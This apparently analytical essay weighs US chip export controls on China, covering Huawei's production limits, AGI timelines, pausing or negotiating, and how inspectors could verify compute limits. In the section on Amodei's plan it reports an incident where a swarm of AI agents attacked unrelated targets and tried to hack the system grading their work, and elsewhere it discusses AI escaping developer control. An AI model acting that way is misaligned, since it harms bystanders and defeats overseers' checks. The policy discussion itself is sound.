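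Chip sales to third countries have time to build habits and standards if AGI is far off. They can also help if it is close, because American developers are short of electricity and could use data centres in countries with a surplus. A new site that takes two years to build will help little if AGI arrives in 2027, and storing model weights abroad gives spies another place to steal them. But a sale that gives American companies more compute and Chinese companies none is useful whenever AGI arrives.

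The main risk is that the chips don't stay with the buyer. At the Senate hearing on 3 December, committee chairman Tim Scott complained of chips diverted through other countries and of Chinese developers remotely using chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Huang told Scott that he now believed computers containing Nvidia's chips were being smuggled (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Nvidia has developed monitoring technology called Fleet Intelligence to help detect smuggling, but Huang conceded in his written statement that no company can stop it alone.

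The gain can disappear if even a small share of the exported chips leaks to China, because a chip adds proportionally more to a small stock than to a large one. Suppose the United States has ten times as much compute as China, and a friendly country buys chips that American developers will use. If more than 1 in 11 of those chips ends up in China, the American lead falls below ten to one. If the buyer uses the chips only for its own purposes, they add nothing to American compute, so any leak to China reduces the lead.

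By that arithmetic, some buyers are better than others. Selling to a Gulf data centre that rents most of its chips to American companies and lets inspectors count them can widen the US lead even if a few chips end up in China. If a Malaysian reseller with unknown customers lost as many, the sale would not widen the lead, however much revenue it brought Nvidia.

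## Whether denial speeds up China's own chipmaking

David Sacks defends selling the H200 to China partly because he expects it to take revenue from Huawei. If he is right, keeping Nvidia out of China gives Chinese chipmakers the customers they need to catch up. That would matter far more if AGI arrived in 2040 than if it arrived in 2028, so people who expect a distant AGI often favour selling to China.

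The claim is that China would make fewer advanced chips, or make them later, if its companies could buy American ones. Chinese progress under the controls doesn't prove this, because China might have made the same progress without them. Denial could speed up indigenisation (China's replacement of foreign chips and tools with its own) by giving Huawei more money to invest, pushing developers to write software for its chips and making Beijing spend more. But chip denial also covers chipmaking tools, and a lack of them slows Chinese factories.

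### What China has to master

Huawei can design good AI chips, but it has to design them for the factories it can use. According to Epoch AI, its main chip this year, the Ascend 950, does about half as many operations a second as Nvidia's H100, which first shipped in 2022. McGuire noticed in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, that the 950 was weaker in Huawei's own plans than the 910C before it. The 910C used two pieces of silicon of about 665 square millimetres each, many of which TSMC reportedly made. The 950 uses two of about 400, probably because SMIC struggles to make large ones. One defect can ruin a piece of silicon, so the yield, or share that works, falls steeply with size. If 70 per cent of 137-square-millimetre phone chips work, only 12 per cent of 800-square-millimetre chips would work at the same defect density.

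The most advanced factories print circuits with extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light, using ASML machines that China can't buy. SMIC has older deep-ultraviolet machines and builds up fine patterns through several exposures, which is slow and expensive. According to CSIS, SMIC reached the 7-nanometre class this way in 2022, well beyond what experts had thought possible. (The nanometre figures are names for generations of technology, not measurements.) SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process for Nvidia's new Rubin chips. Epoch AI doesn't expect SMIC to get past the 5-nanometre class this decade, or China to have its own EUV machines until after 2030. CSIS reported that Huawei was testing a prototype and hoped to manufacture in volume by 2027. If Epoch AI is right, Huawei will miss that target by at least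 three years.

Huawei hopes to get round this by stacking layers of circuits. It expects to match 1.4-nanometre chips by 2031, according to Caixin Global's *Huawei targets 1.4-nanometer chip performance by 2031* (2026). Its AI chips won't use the method until 2030, two years after Nvidia's are due to start using a similar one. Stacking also makes the yield problem worse, because every layer has to work. With the same defects as before, half of two-layer phone chips would work, but only about 1 per cent of the largest two-layer AI chips would. It is unclear whether this unusual method can reach the cutting edge, according to Bloomberg's *Huawei touts chip breakthrough to shorten gap with TSMC* (2026).

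High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is currently the main limit on China's AI chip production. CXMT, China's largest maker of ordinary memory, planned in October to start making an advanced type called HBM3E even though only 20 to 30 per cent of its output worked, compared with about 70 per cent at South Korea's SK Hynix, according to Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026). In tests, CXMT's HBM3E performed more like the previous generation. Downing's *China's memory giants have a record year* (2026) reported that in late November no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume, though Huawei was shipping its own brand from a supplier it hadn't named.

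Software is the remaining step. Huawei released CANN, its counterpart to Nvidia's CUDA, in 2018, and Epoch AI considers it years behind CUDA. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, but it couldn't complete a training run even with help from Huawei engineers, and it went back to Nvidia chips.

### How much Huawei makes

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, with the combined computing power of 880,000 H100s, and that Nvidia will make 5.9 million, equal to 23 million H100s. Measured by computing power, Huawei's output would be less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's, and no more than 6 per cent at the extremes of the estimate.

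Only 240,000 of those 1.5 million chips contain Chinese HBM. About 750,000 use a slower kind of memory, and 430,000 use foreign HBM that Huawei stockpiled before a US ban in December 2024 or smuggled in afterwards. Another 80,000 use HBM smuggled in this year. The stockpile is due to run out this year.

Anthropic's figures of 4 per cent in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027 come from McGuire, who made generous assumptions about Huawei to show that it would still fall behind. McGuire's central estimate is lower.

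| Estimate | Assumption about Huawei | Huawei's computing power as a share of Nvidia's |
|---|---|---|
| McGuire, generous case | 2 million chips in 2026, 4 million in 2027 | 4% in 2026, 2% in 2027 |
| McGuire, central case | 1 million chips in 2026, 2 million in 2027 | Under 3%, falling to 1% by 2027 |
| Epoch AI, all memory | 1.5 million chips in 2026 | Under 4% in 2026 |
| Epoch AI, Chinese HBM only | HBM output grows quickly | About 0.5% in 2026, 1% in 2028 |

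SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* is more optimistic about China's factories. It estimates that SMIC's capacity for advanced chips will grow from 45,000 silicon wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 80,000 in 2027. If SMIC used all of that for Ascend, it could make tens of millions of processor dies a year. A die is only the part of the chip that calculates, however, and it needs memory. McGuire cites an earlier SemiAnalysis estimate that Huawei could make up to 1.5 million dies in 2025 but complete only 200,000 to 300,000 chips, because it lacked HBM. (Epoch AI's estimate for that year is 800,000.)

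Huawei looks somewhat better by memory bandwidth, which often matters more for running models. Using only Chinese HBM, it rises by that measure from 1.4 per cent of Nvidia's level in 2026 to 3.2 per cent in 2028. *China's chip push gains momentum* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that the next version of Huawei's AI chip, the Ascend 960DT, is now due in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters early. The earlier release will help only if Huawei can get enough memory for the chip.

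### The evidence that denial is the cause

China was trying to make its own chips years before October 2022, and Anthropic cites the country's national chip investment fund and its Made in China 2025 industrial strategy as evidence. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* found that Western AI chips were about ten times as fast as the best Chinese ones in 2018, but only three times as fast by the time of Huawei's Ascend 910C. Nvidia has since widened the gap again, and its B300 is nearly seven times as fast as the Ascend 950 on 4-bit numbers.

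China's effort to make its own chips began before the 2022 controls, so they didn't cause it, but they could still have sped it up. They also weren't the first restrictions. In 2019, the United States cut Huawei off from Google's Android, and China lost access to EUV machines. Huawei plans to remove American parts from its whole supply chain, including chip design software, and a company has much more reason to do that after losing a supplier.

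Sales figures give the claim more support. Chinese companies supplied 1.65 million of the 4 million AI chips delivered in China in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60%*. Nvidia's share was 55 per cent, compared with the 95 per cent it claimed before the controls. Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion in 2026, with orders from Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. Without denial, much of that money would probably have gone to Nvidia.

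But more customers don't necessarily lead to more chips. Huawei and three other Chinese chipmakers have raised their prices by 20 to 50 per cent because memory is scarce and expensive. Extra demand won't raise this year's output at a company that already sells everything it can make. The company could invest the extra profit, but the Chinese state was already paying for much of the expansion. The industry association SEMI forecast that China would spend $38 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2025, more than eight times the increase in Huawei's AI chip revenue.

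CXMT's decision to make HBM3E at such poor yields is the clearest case of denial speeding up Chinese chipmaking. Chinese chipmakers were paying several times the normal price for smuggled HBM, so they had reason to accept expensive memory from CXMT. If they could have bought SK Hynix's product freely, CXMT might have waited to start production until its own had improved. But denial probably didn't start the research, because CXMT had begun developing HBM3E as early as 2024 and Washington tightened its HBM controls only that December.

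Beijing's own restrictions weaken the claim that denial speeds up China's chipmaking. In 2025, Chinese officials advised companies to avoid Nvidia's H20 and RTX Pro 6000D, according to GuruFocus' *China's AI Gambit*. Beijing now seems more likely to be protecting Huawei's sales than bargaining for better chips, because it let in few of the much better H200s when Washington offered them. McGuire thought the refusal of the H20 was almost certainly a bargaining tactic, which was plausible at the time, and Beijing may still be holding out for Blackwell. If it means to reserve much of the market for Chinese chips whatever Washington allows, American sales will take little business from Huawei.

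Even if American restrictions led Beijing to distrust American supply, Washington can't undo that by approving another chip for export. Chinese companies also may not see imports as a threat to self-sufficiency. Anthropic quotes an executive at a Chinese cloud company who dismissed the idea that buying American chips would slow China's efforts, though anyone who wanted the chips would have reason to say that.

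Denial probably helps Huawei most in software. After the failure with R2, DeepSeek adapted V4 to Ascend chips and now serves some of its users on them. Each large user finds faults that Huawei can fix, and better software attracts more users. Huawei doesn't need an EUV machine to improve CANN, so tool controls can't offset this gain. Epoch AI thinks the process has only begun, since Chinese developers still prefer Nvidia chips when they can get them.

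### What a fair comparison would need

Nobody can observe how China's chipmaking would have developed if it had been free to buy Nvidia's best chips since 2022. The next best test would compare parts of the chip industry that faced denial with similar parts that didn't, before and after each control. It would have to separate the effects of controls on chips from those of controls on chipmaking tools. It would also have to count only chips made entirely from Chinese parts, because Huawei has used stockpiled foreign HBM and TSMC silicon, so its total output overstates what China can make itself. Finally, it would need a realistic estimate of how many American chips Beijing would have allowed in without the controls.

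Memory chips offer a rough version of this test. Chinese companies could buy ordinary memory chips from South Korea and the United States throughout this period, yet CXMT still became the fourth-largest supplier, with 10 per cent of world revenue. This counts against the idea that China would stop building chips if it could buy them. Chinese companies couldn't freely buy advanced HBM after 2024, and CXMT remains at least a generation behind in making it. That doesn't show that denial slows China down, because HBM is harder to make than ordinary memory and CXMT lacks some of the tools.

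Denial seems to influence where China puts its effort. Stacking chips requires bonding machines, most of which the United States doesn't control. At Besi, the Dutch company that leads the market for one type, China's share of sales rose from about 27 per cent in the first half of 2025 to 45 per cent in the fourth quarter. Chinese engineers might have worked on stacking even without denial, as Nvidia's engineers are doing, but they have fewer alternatives than Nvidia's do.

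### Selling chips while denying tools, or the reverse

Chips help China soon but become outdated quickly, while chipmaking machines take longer to help and stay useful for longer. The same mix of policies therefore has different results in 2028 and in 2035.

| US policy | China in 2028 | China in 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Deny chips and tools | Least compute | Chipmakers with plenty of customers but poor machines |
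| Sell chips, deny tools | Much more compute, if Beijing admits the chips | Probably the weakest chip industry |
| Deny chips, sell tools | Slightly more compute than under full denial | Probably the strongest chip industry |
| Sell chips and tools | Most compute | Good machines, but competition from Nvidia |

Denying China chips while selling it chipmaking machines is the worst combination for the United States if AGI is far off, because it gives Chinese chipmakers both customers and equipment. Current policy partly does this. According to Epoch AI, the controls don't cover most of the machines for bonding two layers of circuits, though they do cover some of those needed for higher yields and a third layer. New controls on machines take about five years to affect AI models, so restricting bonding machines in 2027 would start to affect models in the early 2030s. Huawei plans to use stacked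 circuits in its AI chips shortly before then.

HBM belongs with the tools in this comparison because Huawei can't finish its best chips without it, but denying HBM takes effect much faster than denying tools. Smuggling could make up only part of the loss. If Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as China could supply it with in 2028, at a cost of more than $40 billion, its output would still be about 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

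Selling chips to slow Huawei down makes little sense if AGI is near. McGuire considers a case in which Nvidia sells China three million H200s in one year. An H200 has about the same computing power as an H100, and Huawei could make chips equal to about one million H100s in 2028 with Chinese HBM. So even if the sales eliminated Huawei's production of such chips in both 2027 and 2028, China would have more compute than without the H200s.

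By 2030, selling chips to China could leave it with less compute than denial would. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for Chinese memory, Huawei makes chips equal to 12 to 18 million H100s that year. If earlier sales had reduced this output by a quarter, China would lose at least as much compute in 2030 alone as it had gained from three million H200s, which would be nearly obsolete by then. But a single year of sales would hardly keep Chinese buyers away from Huawei until 2030. Nvidia would have to keep selling, and each year's sales would add to China's compute.

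### When China might close the gap

Forecasts of when China will catch up differ partly because they measure different things. Bernstein Research has the earliest date, expecting China's capacity to make AI chips to exceed its demand by 2028, according to Forkast. Morgan Stanley expects Chinese suppliers to have 86 per cent of a $67 billion home market in 2030, according to Wccftech's *Huawei Is The Biggest Winner In China's AI Market After NVIDIA Pullout*. Both forecasts measure self-sufficiency, which a country can reach while remaining short of compute. Nvidia already takes in more than $67 billion a quarter, so China could supply nearly all of its home market and still be far behind. Bernstein's date also looks early because Chinese chipmakers are raising prices and Huawei has postponed exports to meet demand at home.

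Huawei's 2031 target is for transistor density, and the company would still have to make the chips in large numbers. Epoch AI thinks Huawei is unlikely to match Nvidia by 2030 in either performance or output. In its optimistic scenario, Huawei's output in 2030 is only 12 to 18 per cent of Nvidia's in 2028. If Nvidia keeps doubling its output each year after 2028, it will make 22 to 33 times as much as Huawei in 2030. Huawei would then need to grow twice as fast as Nvidia for about five years to catch up, around 2035. If Nvidia's output stopped growing in 2028, Huawei could catch up by about 2033. Rhodium Group estimates a smaller gap for 2030, as little as fivefold under strict enforcement, but it counts all the compute China owns or rents, including foreign chips.

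Denial stops working once China can replace the chips it would otherwise have bought, and when that happens depends on what Washington would otherwise allow it to buy. McGuire estimates that 2028 or 2029 is the earliest China could make as much compute in a year as three million H200s provide. Refusing to sell H200s might therefore achieve little after about 2030. Refusing unlimited sales of Nvidia's best chips could matter until the mid-2030s, or longer if China makes less progress on memory chips than expected.

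If AGI arrives by 2028, speeding up China's own chipmaking does the United States almost no harm, because the progress comes too late to help China. If AGI arrives between 2029 and the early 2030s, denying China the best chips still limits its compute, even if denial has made Huawei stronger than it would otherwise have been. The objection is strongest if AGI arrives around the time China catches up.

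Suppose denial brings that date forward by two years, from the end of 2036 to the end of 2034, and starts reducing China's compute at the end of 2027. On the invented long forecast used earlier, AGI has about a 49 per cent chance of arriving while denial is holding China back, and about a 12 per cent chance of arriving in the two years when denial has made China stronger. On the short forecast, the chances are about 52 and 6 per cent, if the pace after 2035 stays the same. The odds therefore favour denial on both forecasts, though someone who expects AGI specifically in the mid-2030s has good reason to worry about speeding China up.

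## Whether unsolved alignment calls for a pause or an agreement with China instead

Comparing the years when denial holds China back with the years when it makes China stronger assumes that the United States would benefit from reaching AGI first. Whether it would depends on whether alignment has been solved. If it hasn't, an American company could lose control of AGI as easily as a Chinese one, and the main danger would be the system itself. Someone who believes this and expects AGI soon may conclude that both countries should slow down together, because little time remains to solve alignment.

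Many people who favour denial fear both losing control of AI and China using it, but they don't always reconcile the two fears. Bauschard (2026) observes in *The Race to What?* that Amodei warns of AI escaping human control but, when writing about China, assumes that the same systems will obey the Chinese state. Both fears could be right, because AI that can pilot an army's drones may arrive before AI that can escape. But the risk of escape reduces the value of a lead. If an American AGI had a 30 per cent chance of escaping its developers' control, building it first would lose at least 30 per cent of its value, and much more if the escape did great harm.

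### The case against racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that racing harms even the country most likely to win. They say a country is racing when its AI policy aims mainly at reaching AGI first, so it avoids slowing itself down and tries to slow its competitors. Denying a rival chips does slow a competitor, but a country that also slowed its own developers would not be racing by this definition.

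They find four assumptions behind the case for racing:

- AGI is technically feasible soon.
- A country that controls AGI while its competitors don't can dominate the world completely, which is more than a decisive lead requires.
- National security and prosperity depend on which country gets that power.
- Some other country is already racing or is likely to.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum begin by granting all four, but argue that racing would still make catastrophes (events that kill at least 100 million people or do comparable harm) more likely. Misaligned AGI could seize power, but so could a small group using AGI that obeys it. A rival could start a war to stop the project. Rapid disruptions could weaken institutions until they collapse, or people could hand over decisions to AI until they were no longer in charge. Technical alignment only prevents misaligned AGI from seizing power.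 The other dangers require laws, treaties and new institutions, and legislators can't speed up their work tenfold to match AI researchers.

Racing also makes safety research less useful. In a simple model from Joe Carlsmith, AI is safe as long as a developer's most capable system stays within the range that the developer knows how to handle. Tests can show that the next system will fall outside this range, but that helps only a developer that can stop. If progress doubles in speed, researchers also have half as long to study each model before a better one replaces it.

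Supporters of racing reply that alignment researchers need advanced models, both to study and to do some of the research. That is a reason to keep building better models, but it doesn't show that anyone should build them as fast as possible.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then question whether AGI would bring dominance. A country might need to be many steps ahead, and rivals could prevent that by stealing its models. Rapid self-improvement might create a large enough gap, but it would also make the leader more likely to lose control of its AI, and then no country would gain the power it raced for. This is a serious problem for the usual case for denying China chips, which relies on rapid self-improvement to turn a lead of months into a decisive one.

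They also doubted in 2025 that anyone was racing, since governments were investing little in frontier AI and researchers still moved between countries. It is less clear now that nobody is racing. In September 2026 President Trump said that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to Associated Press' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). But Chinese companies still spend far less on AI than American ones, which suggests that China isn't racing as hard as it could.

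Their argument changes the payoffs that the racing view assigns to each outcome. Higher numbers are better:

| What the two countries do | Value to one's own country on the racing view | Value after Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 3 | 3 |
| Only one's own country races | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 |

On the racing view, a country does better by racing whatever its rival does. With the revised numbers, racing has no advantage over restraint if the rival holds back, but it is still better if the rival races (1 against 0). Restraint is therefore the better policy only if it makes the rival less likely to race. For example, if China were 90 per cent likely to race if the United States raced, US restraint would have to reduce that chance to below 60 per cent to be the better policy.

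Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum care more about the order of the outcomes than the exact numbers, and they argue that restraint would influence the rival. They leave out the possibility that losing control would be worse than losing to a rival, which would make racing look even worse. But their case depends heavily on how Beijing would respond, which we can't determine from payoff tables.

### Pausing first and negotiating afterwards

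Eli Lifland argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to build superintelligence regardless, American developers would resume as slowly as they could without losing, while Washington tried to slow China down. Denying China chips could be part of that effort.

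Lifland thinks it would take many years of slower development to make the risk very small, but the United States isn't many years ahead of China. If Chinese models trail by about seven months, as Epoch AI's average suggests, a six-month American pause would use up nearly the whole lead. It might use up less, because Chinese developers learn partly by copying American models and would have no new ones to copy. But no country could pause alone for five years without falling behind, so a long pause requires an agreement.

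A halt also has to cover research, not just large training runs. If methods improved threefold a year during a two-year ban on large runs, developers could do nine times as much with the same chips by the end of it. Lifland estimates that delaying a pretraining run by six weeks while research continues would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though this estimate may be slightly too low.

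The signatories would also need a way to punish cheating. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum want penalties that would hurt a violator more than complying would, so that careful developers gain an advantage over reckless ones. They admit that few people have proposed penalties strong enough, and suggest severe economic sanctions as a starting point. Sanctions might not deter a government that expected AGI to make it dominant within months. A long halt would also delay any cures and economic growth that AGI could bring, and that delay matters more to people who think the risk is small.

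### Amodei's plan to slow down at home and deny China chips

Amodei wants American developers to slow down but not halt, and his plan is the clearest attempt to combine restraint with denying China chips. He gave two reasons for slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). The first is that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second is what he calls the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that graded their work. He fears that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet.

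His plan has three steps, which don't have to happen strictly in order. Companies would let independent evaluators work inside them with roughly the access employees have, as Anthropic has begun to do. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

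Amodei also argues that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so studying their alignment would have taught researchers little. Today's models misbehave in ways worth studying. On this view, a pause is more useful when AGI is near, because the models researchers can study then resemble the ones they are worried about.

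According to Bauschard, Amodei argues that democracies can slow AI development only by as much as they lead China. On this argument, each month that chip denial adds to China's lag gives American developers another month to spend on safety. Amodei therefore asked Washington to withhold chips and chipmaking equipment from China and to crack down on smuggling and remote access, as Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*.

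In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) called for "holding the line on export controls" while seeking coordination with China on safety. Amodei wrote that stopping or pausing AI development was infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states must not build AI first. Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) says Amodei also supports the three chip bills before Congress.

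The American lead may be too short for the slowdown of a year or two that Amodei wants. If strict enforcement added three months to a seven-month lag, American developers could slow down by about ten months before losing their lead. The waiting period he proposed in November would use up less of that lead. For perhaps 60 to 90 days after building a significantly better model, a developer could not use it to improve future ones. Lifland estimates that this would delay a superhuman AI researcher by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The United States could impose the waiting period without any agreement, but a few months are enough only if alignment is nearly solved.

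American restraint doesn't prevent a Chinese developer from building unsafe AI when it catches up. So American researchers would have to use the time before then to make something that still protects people afterwards, such as better defences against rogue AI or alignment methods that Chinese developers also adopt. The United States would have a strong reason to give those methods away, but it might hesitate because methods that make a model follow instructions more reliably also make it more useful to an army.

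### Whether a lead makes China more willing to talk

Anthropic claims that a large American lead would make talks with Beijing on AI safety more productive, because a country losing a race gains more from an agreement to stop it. Supporters of controls add that Beijing would have less reason to sign an agreement if Washington gave China equal access to chips before the talks.

But a lead also makes the leader less willing to accept limits. Qi (2026) reports in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* that House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that the United States could not have a moratorium on AI development without losing its edge to China. Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China won't accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. They think the United States should be prepared to threaten to throttle China's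 AI, but should use the threat to get an agreement that binds both countries.

Chinese critics say that Amodei's plan contradicts itself. Xiang Ligang, a technology policy observer quoted in Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), objected that Amodei accepts the need for China's cooperation while advocating restrictions on its chips, computing power and models. Amodei does write that these measures would significantly widen America's lead over the next three to five years. A Global Times editorial called his essay a "Cold War playbook", according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026). Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that fearmongering and confrontation would only disrupt global AI governance.

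Global Times is a state-backed newspaper and chose experts who agreed with its line. One of them, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, stressed that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models, which is true but doesn't make Amodei wrong. Xiang's objection is stronger. If the United States slows down only as far as its lead allows while widening that lead, it is asking China to agree to stay behind.

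Governments have combined cooperation and containment before. During the Cold War, Western countries restricted exports of advanced technology to the Soviet Union while Washington and Moscow negotiated limits on nuclear weapons. But the two sides had roughly comparable nuclear forces by then, so neither had to sign a treaty that made it clearly inferior. The United States and China would start from a large gap in compute. To answer Xiang's objection, Washington would probably have to accept real limits on its own developers or relax some controls as China complied.

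In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026), Singer thinks Beijing's refusal probably reflects geopolitics and may change as Chinese companies see more evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models. If so, denying China chips might delay that change, because weaker Chinese models would take longer to produce the evidence.

### What companies and governments have done

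In July 2026 employees of leading AI companies published an open letter asking for tools to control the pace of automated AI development. Nearly 1,400 had signed it by mid-September, according to Leicht and Singer. Sam Altman and Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's first essay, but the companies have not agreed on what a slower pace means. They could measure it by their models' abilities, by the compute they use or by how much of that compute goes to building new systems. They may also need the government's permission, because an agreement among competitors to slow down could breach antitrust law, but Trump has shown little interest in helping.

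The US and Chinese governments have agreed on much less than the letter asks for. During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September, they agreed to set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical and contain no limits on development and no inspections. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, had urged the two sides to use their September talks to share concerns about losing control of AI and begin discussing its pace.

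The leaders also describe the problem differently. Xi said that AI must develop under human control, while Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that it could threaten humanity, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026). They discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed they needed some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

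The incident channel could still be valuable in an emergency. If a swarm of American AI agents attacked a Chinese power company, US officials could use it to explain that nobody had ordered the attack. But the channel doesn't give researchers more time to solve alignment.

### How inspectors could use chips to check a limit

If both governments wanted a limit, each would need to be able to check that the other was keeping to it. People can copy ideas and model weights in secret, but large numbers of chips are harder to hide because they need buildings, electricity and cooling. There are also few developers to watch. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* puts the number of frontier developers at about two dozen across both countries, and argues that cooperation will become harder as commercial networks expand.

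A training run's total computing equals the number of chips multiplied by their speed and by the time they run. Suppose a treaty banned runs of more than 10^26 operations. An H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations a second. If developers get 40 per cent of that, one chip would need about 2.9 million days to reach the limit. The table shows how long a hidden cluster would take, and how much power it would use if each chip drew as much as those at Colossus 1.

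| Hidden H100s | Time to finish the forbidden run | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1 month | 150 megawatts |
| 10,000 | 10 months | 15 megawatts |
| 1,000 | 8 years | 1.5 megawatts |

Inspectors would therefore have to find any cluster of more than a few thousand chips, but not every chip. The limit would also have to fall over time. If methods improve threefold a year, then after two years a training run will need only one ninth of the computing power to produce an equally capable model, and 1,000 chips could finish that run in less than a year.

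Inspectors could combine several kinds of evidence:

- Production records show how many advanced chips exist, because only a few companies make them.
- Satellite images reveal large data centres but give only a rough count of the chips inside, as at Horinger.
- Site visits let inspectors count the chips and compare the electricity they use with the work that the operator has declared.
- Training records let inspectors repeat a random part of a declared run and check that it gives the same result.

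Checking what the chips are doing is harder than counting them, because the same chips can train a model or serve customers. Reinforcement learning makes the two uses harder to tell apart, since it looks much like inference. Inspectors might also steal trade secrets. Singer calls the science of verification "nascent" and says it is not yet clear what is technically possible.

Each country would also need to trust the other's reports. Amodei's embedded evaluators could read a company's internal records, but Beijing is unlikely to trust an American organisation's report on Anthropic, especially when Anthropic redacts the evidence. Chinese inspectors would probably want to visit American data centres themselves, and the United States has many more data centres to open to inspection than China does.

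### Whether denial makes chips easier to count

Denying China chips leaves it with fewer to hide from inspectors. It also gives Washington something to offer in return for inspections, such as licensed chips that report their location.

But denial has also led to smuggling, which makes compute harder to track. The high and low ends of Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled compute are about 1.3 million H100-equivalents apart, enough to finish the forbidden run in under three days if someone gathered the chips in one place. Inspectors who couldn't account for those chips couldn't be confident that China was complying. Licensed chips are much easier to trace, because the seller knows who bought them. A company that rents out chips also knows where they are and how much power they use.

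A leaky ban is therefore worse for verification than either open sales, which leave records, or a tight ban, which leaves few chips to find. Even if enforcement improved, inspectors would still have to find the chips already smuggled into China. They could offer Beijing an amnesty for declaring them, but they would have trouble telling whether it had declared them all.

Chinese-made chips would also make an agreement harder to verify. Nvidia and TSMC could give inspectors their production records, but only Beijing could order Huawei and SMIC to do so. If denying China chips shifts more of its computing to Huawei, a future agreement will depend more on Beijing's honesty and less on records that Washington can obtain on its own.

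### What each policy does with the time gained

In 2023, Amodei asked what anyone would do with the extra time gained from a pause. That question is a good test of any policy that delays China. Supporters of chip denial have at least three different answers, and a mutual limit offers a fourth.

| Policy | Use of the time | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Denial to win | American developers pull further ahead | They can control what they build |
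| Denial to buy time for safety | American developers slow down and work on alignment | They really do slow down, and months are enough |
| Denial as a bargaining chip | Governments negotiate | Washington will relax the controls if China agrees to limits |
| Mutual limit with verification | Both countries work on alignment and new institutions | Each can detect cheating in time |

Denying China chips to win the AI race makes sense if alignment is easy or if developers solve it as they go. Chhabra (2025), testifying for Anthropic before a Senate committee, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. That is a reason to keep a lead, but it leaves open how to use one. If alignment is hard, American developers who continue at full speed will reach dangerous systems as soon as they would have without denial.

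Using denial to buy time for safety requires both denying China the chips and slowing American developers, and the United States has only partly done the first. The three chip bills, as their sponsors have presented them, would not make American developers slow down. Lifland estimates that applying Anthropic's experimental 14-day wait throughout a period of rapid self-improvement would delay the main milestones by about two to four weeks. A legislator who supports denial for the sake of safety should therefore want a waiting period or something similar in the same law. Otherwise the companies will decide how to use the time, and competition will push them to use it to build better models.

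Washington can use the chip controls to bargain with China only if it is able to lift them. That conflicts with the aim of writing the controls into law so that a president can't easily reverse them, though Congress could add an exception for a verified agreement. Rented compute would be a better offer than chips, because Washington could restore access in stages and withdraw it if China cheated.

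A mutual limit could give researchers in both countries the most time to work on alignment, perhaps years, but it would also take the longest to arrange. The first treaty limiting American and Soviet nuclear arsenals took about two and a half years to negotiate, and counting missile silos by satellite was far easier than checking what a chip is computing is now. If AGI arrives in 2027, the two governments probably can't agree on full inspections before then. They might manage something simpler, such as declaring every data centre above 100 megawatts and matching each other's waiting periods, while their engineers work out how to check the rest.

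## Whether denial raises the risk of sabotage, retaliation or war

Until the United States and China can inspect each other's data centres, each has to guess what the other would do with a lead in AI. Many supporters of chip denial favour it because they believe that AGI is near and that whoever reaches it first may dominate. If Chinese officials believe the same, they might conclude that China must stop the United States before it is too late, which could make denial dangerous.

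### How expecting AGI could lead to an attack

A country starts a preventive war because it expects to be weaker later. The political scientist James Fearon explained in 1995 that negotiation may fail to avert such a war because nothing will make the rising country keep a promise not to abuse its strength once it is strong. Fearon also contributed to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues that considers whether the uncertain years before AGI are more dangerous than the race itself.

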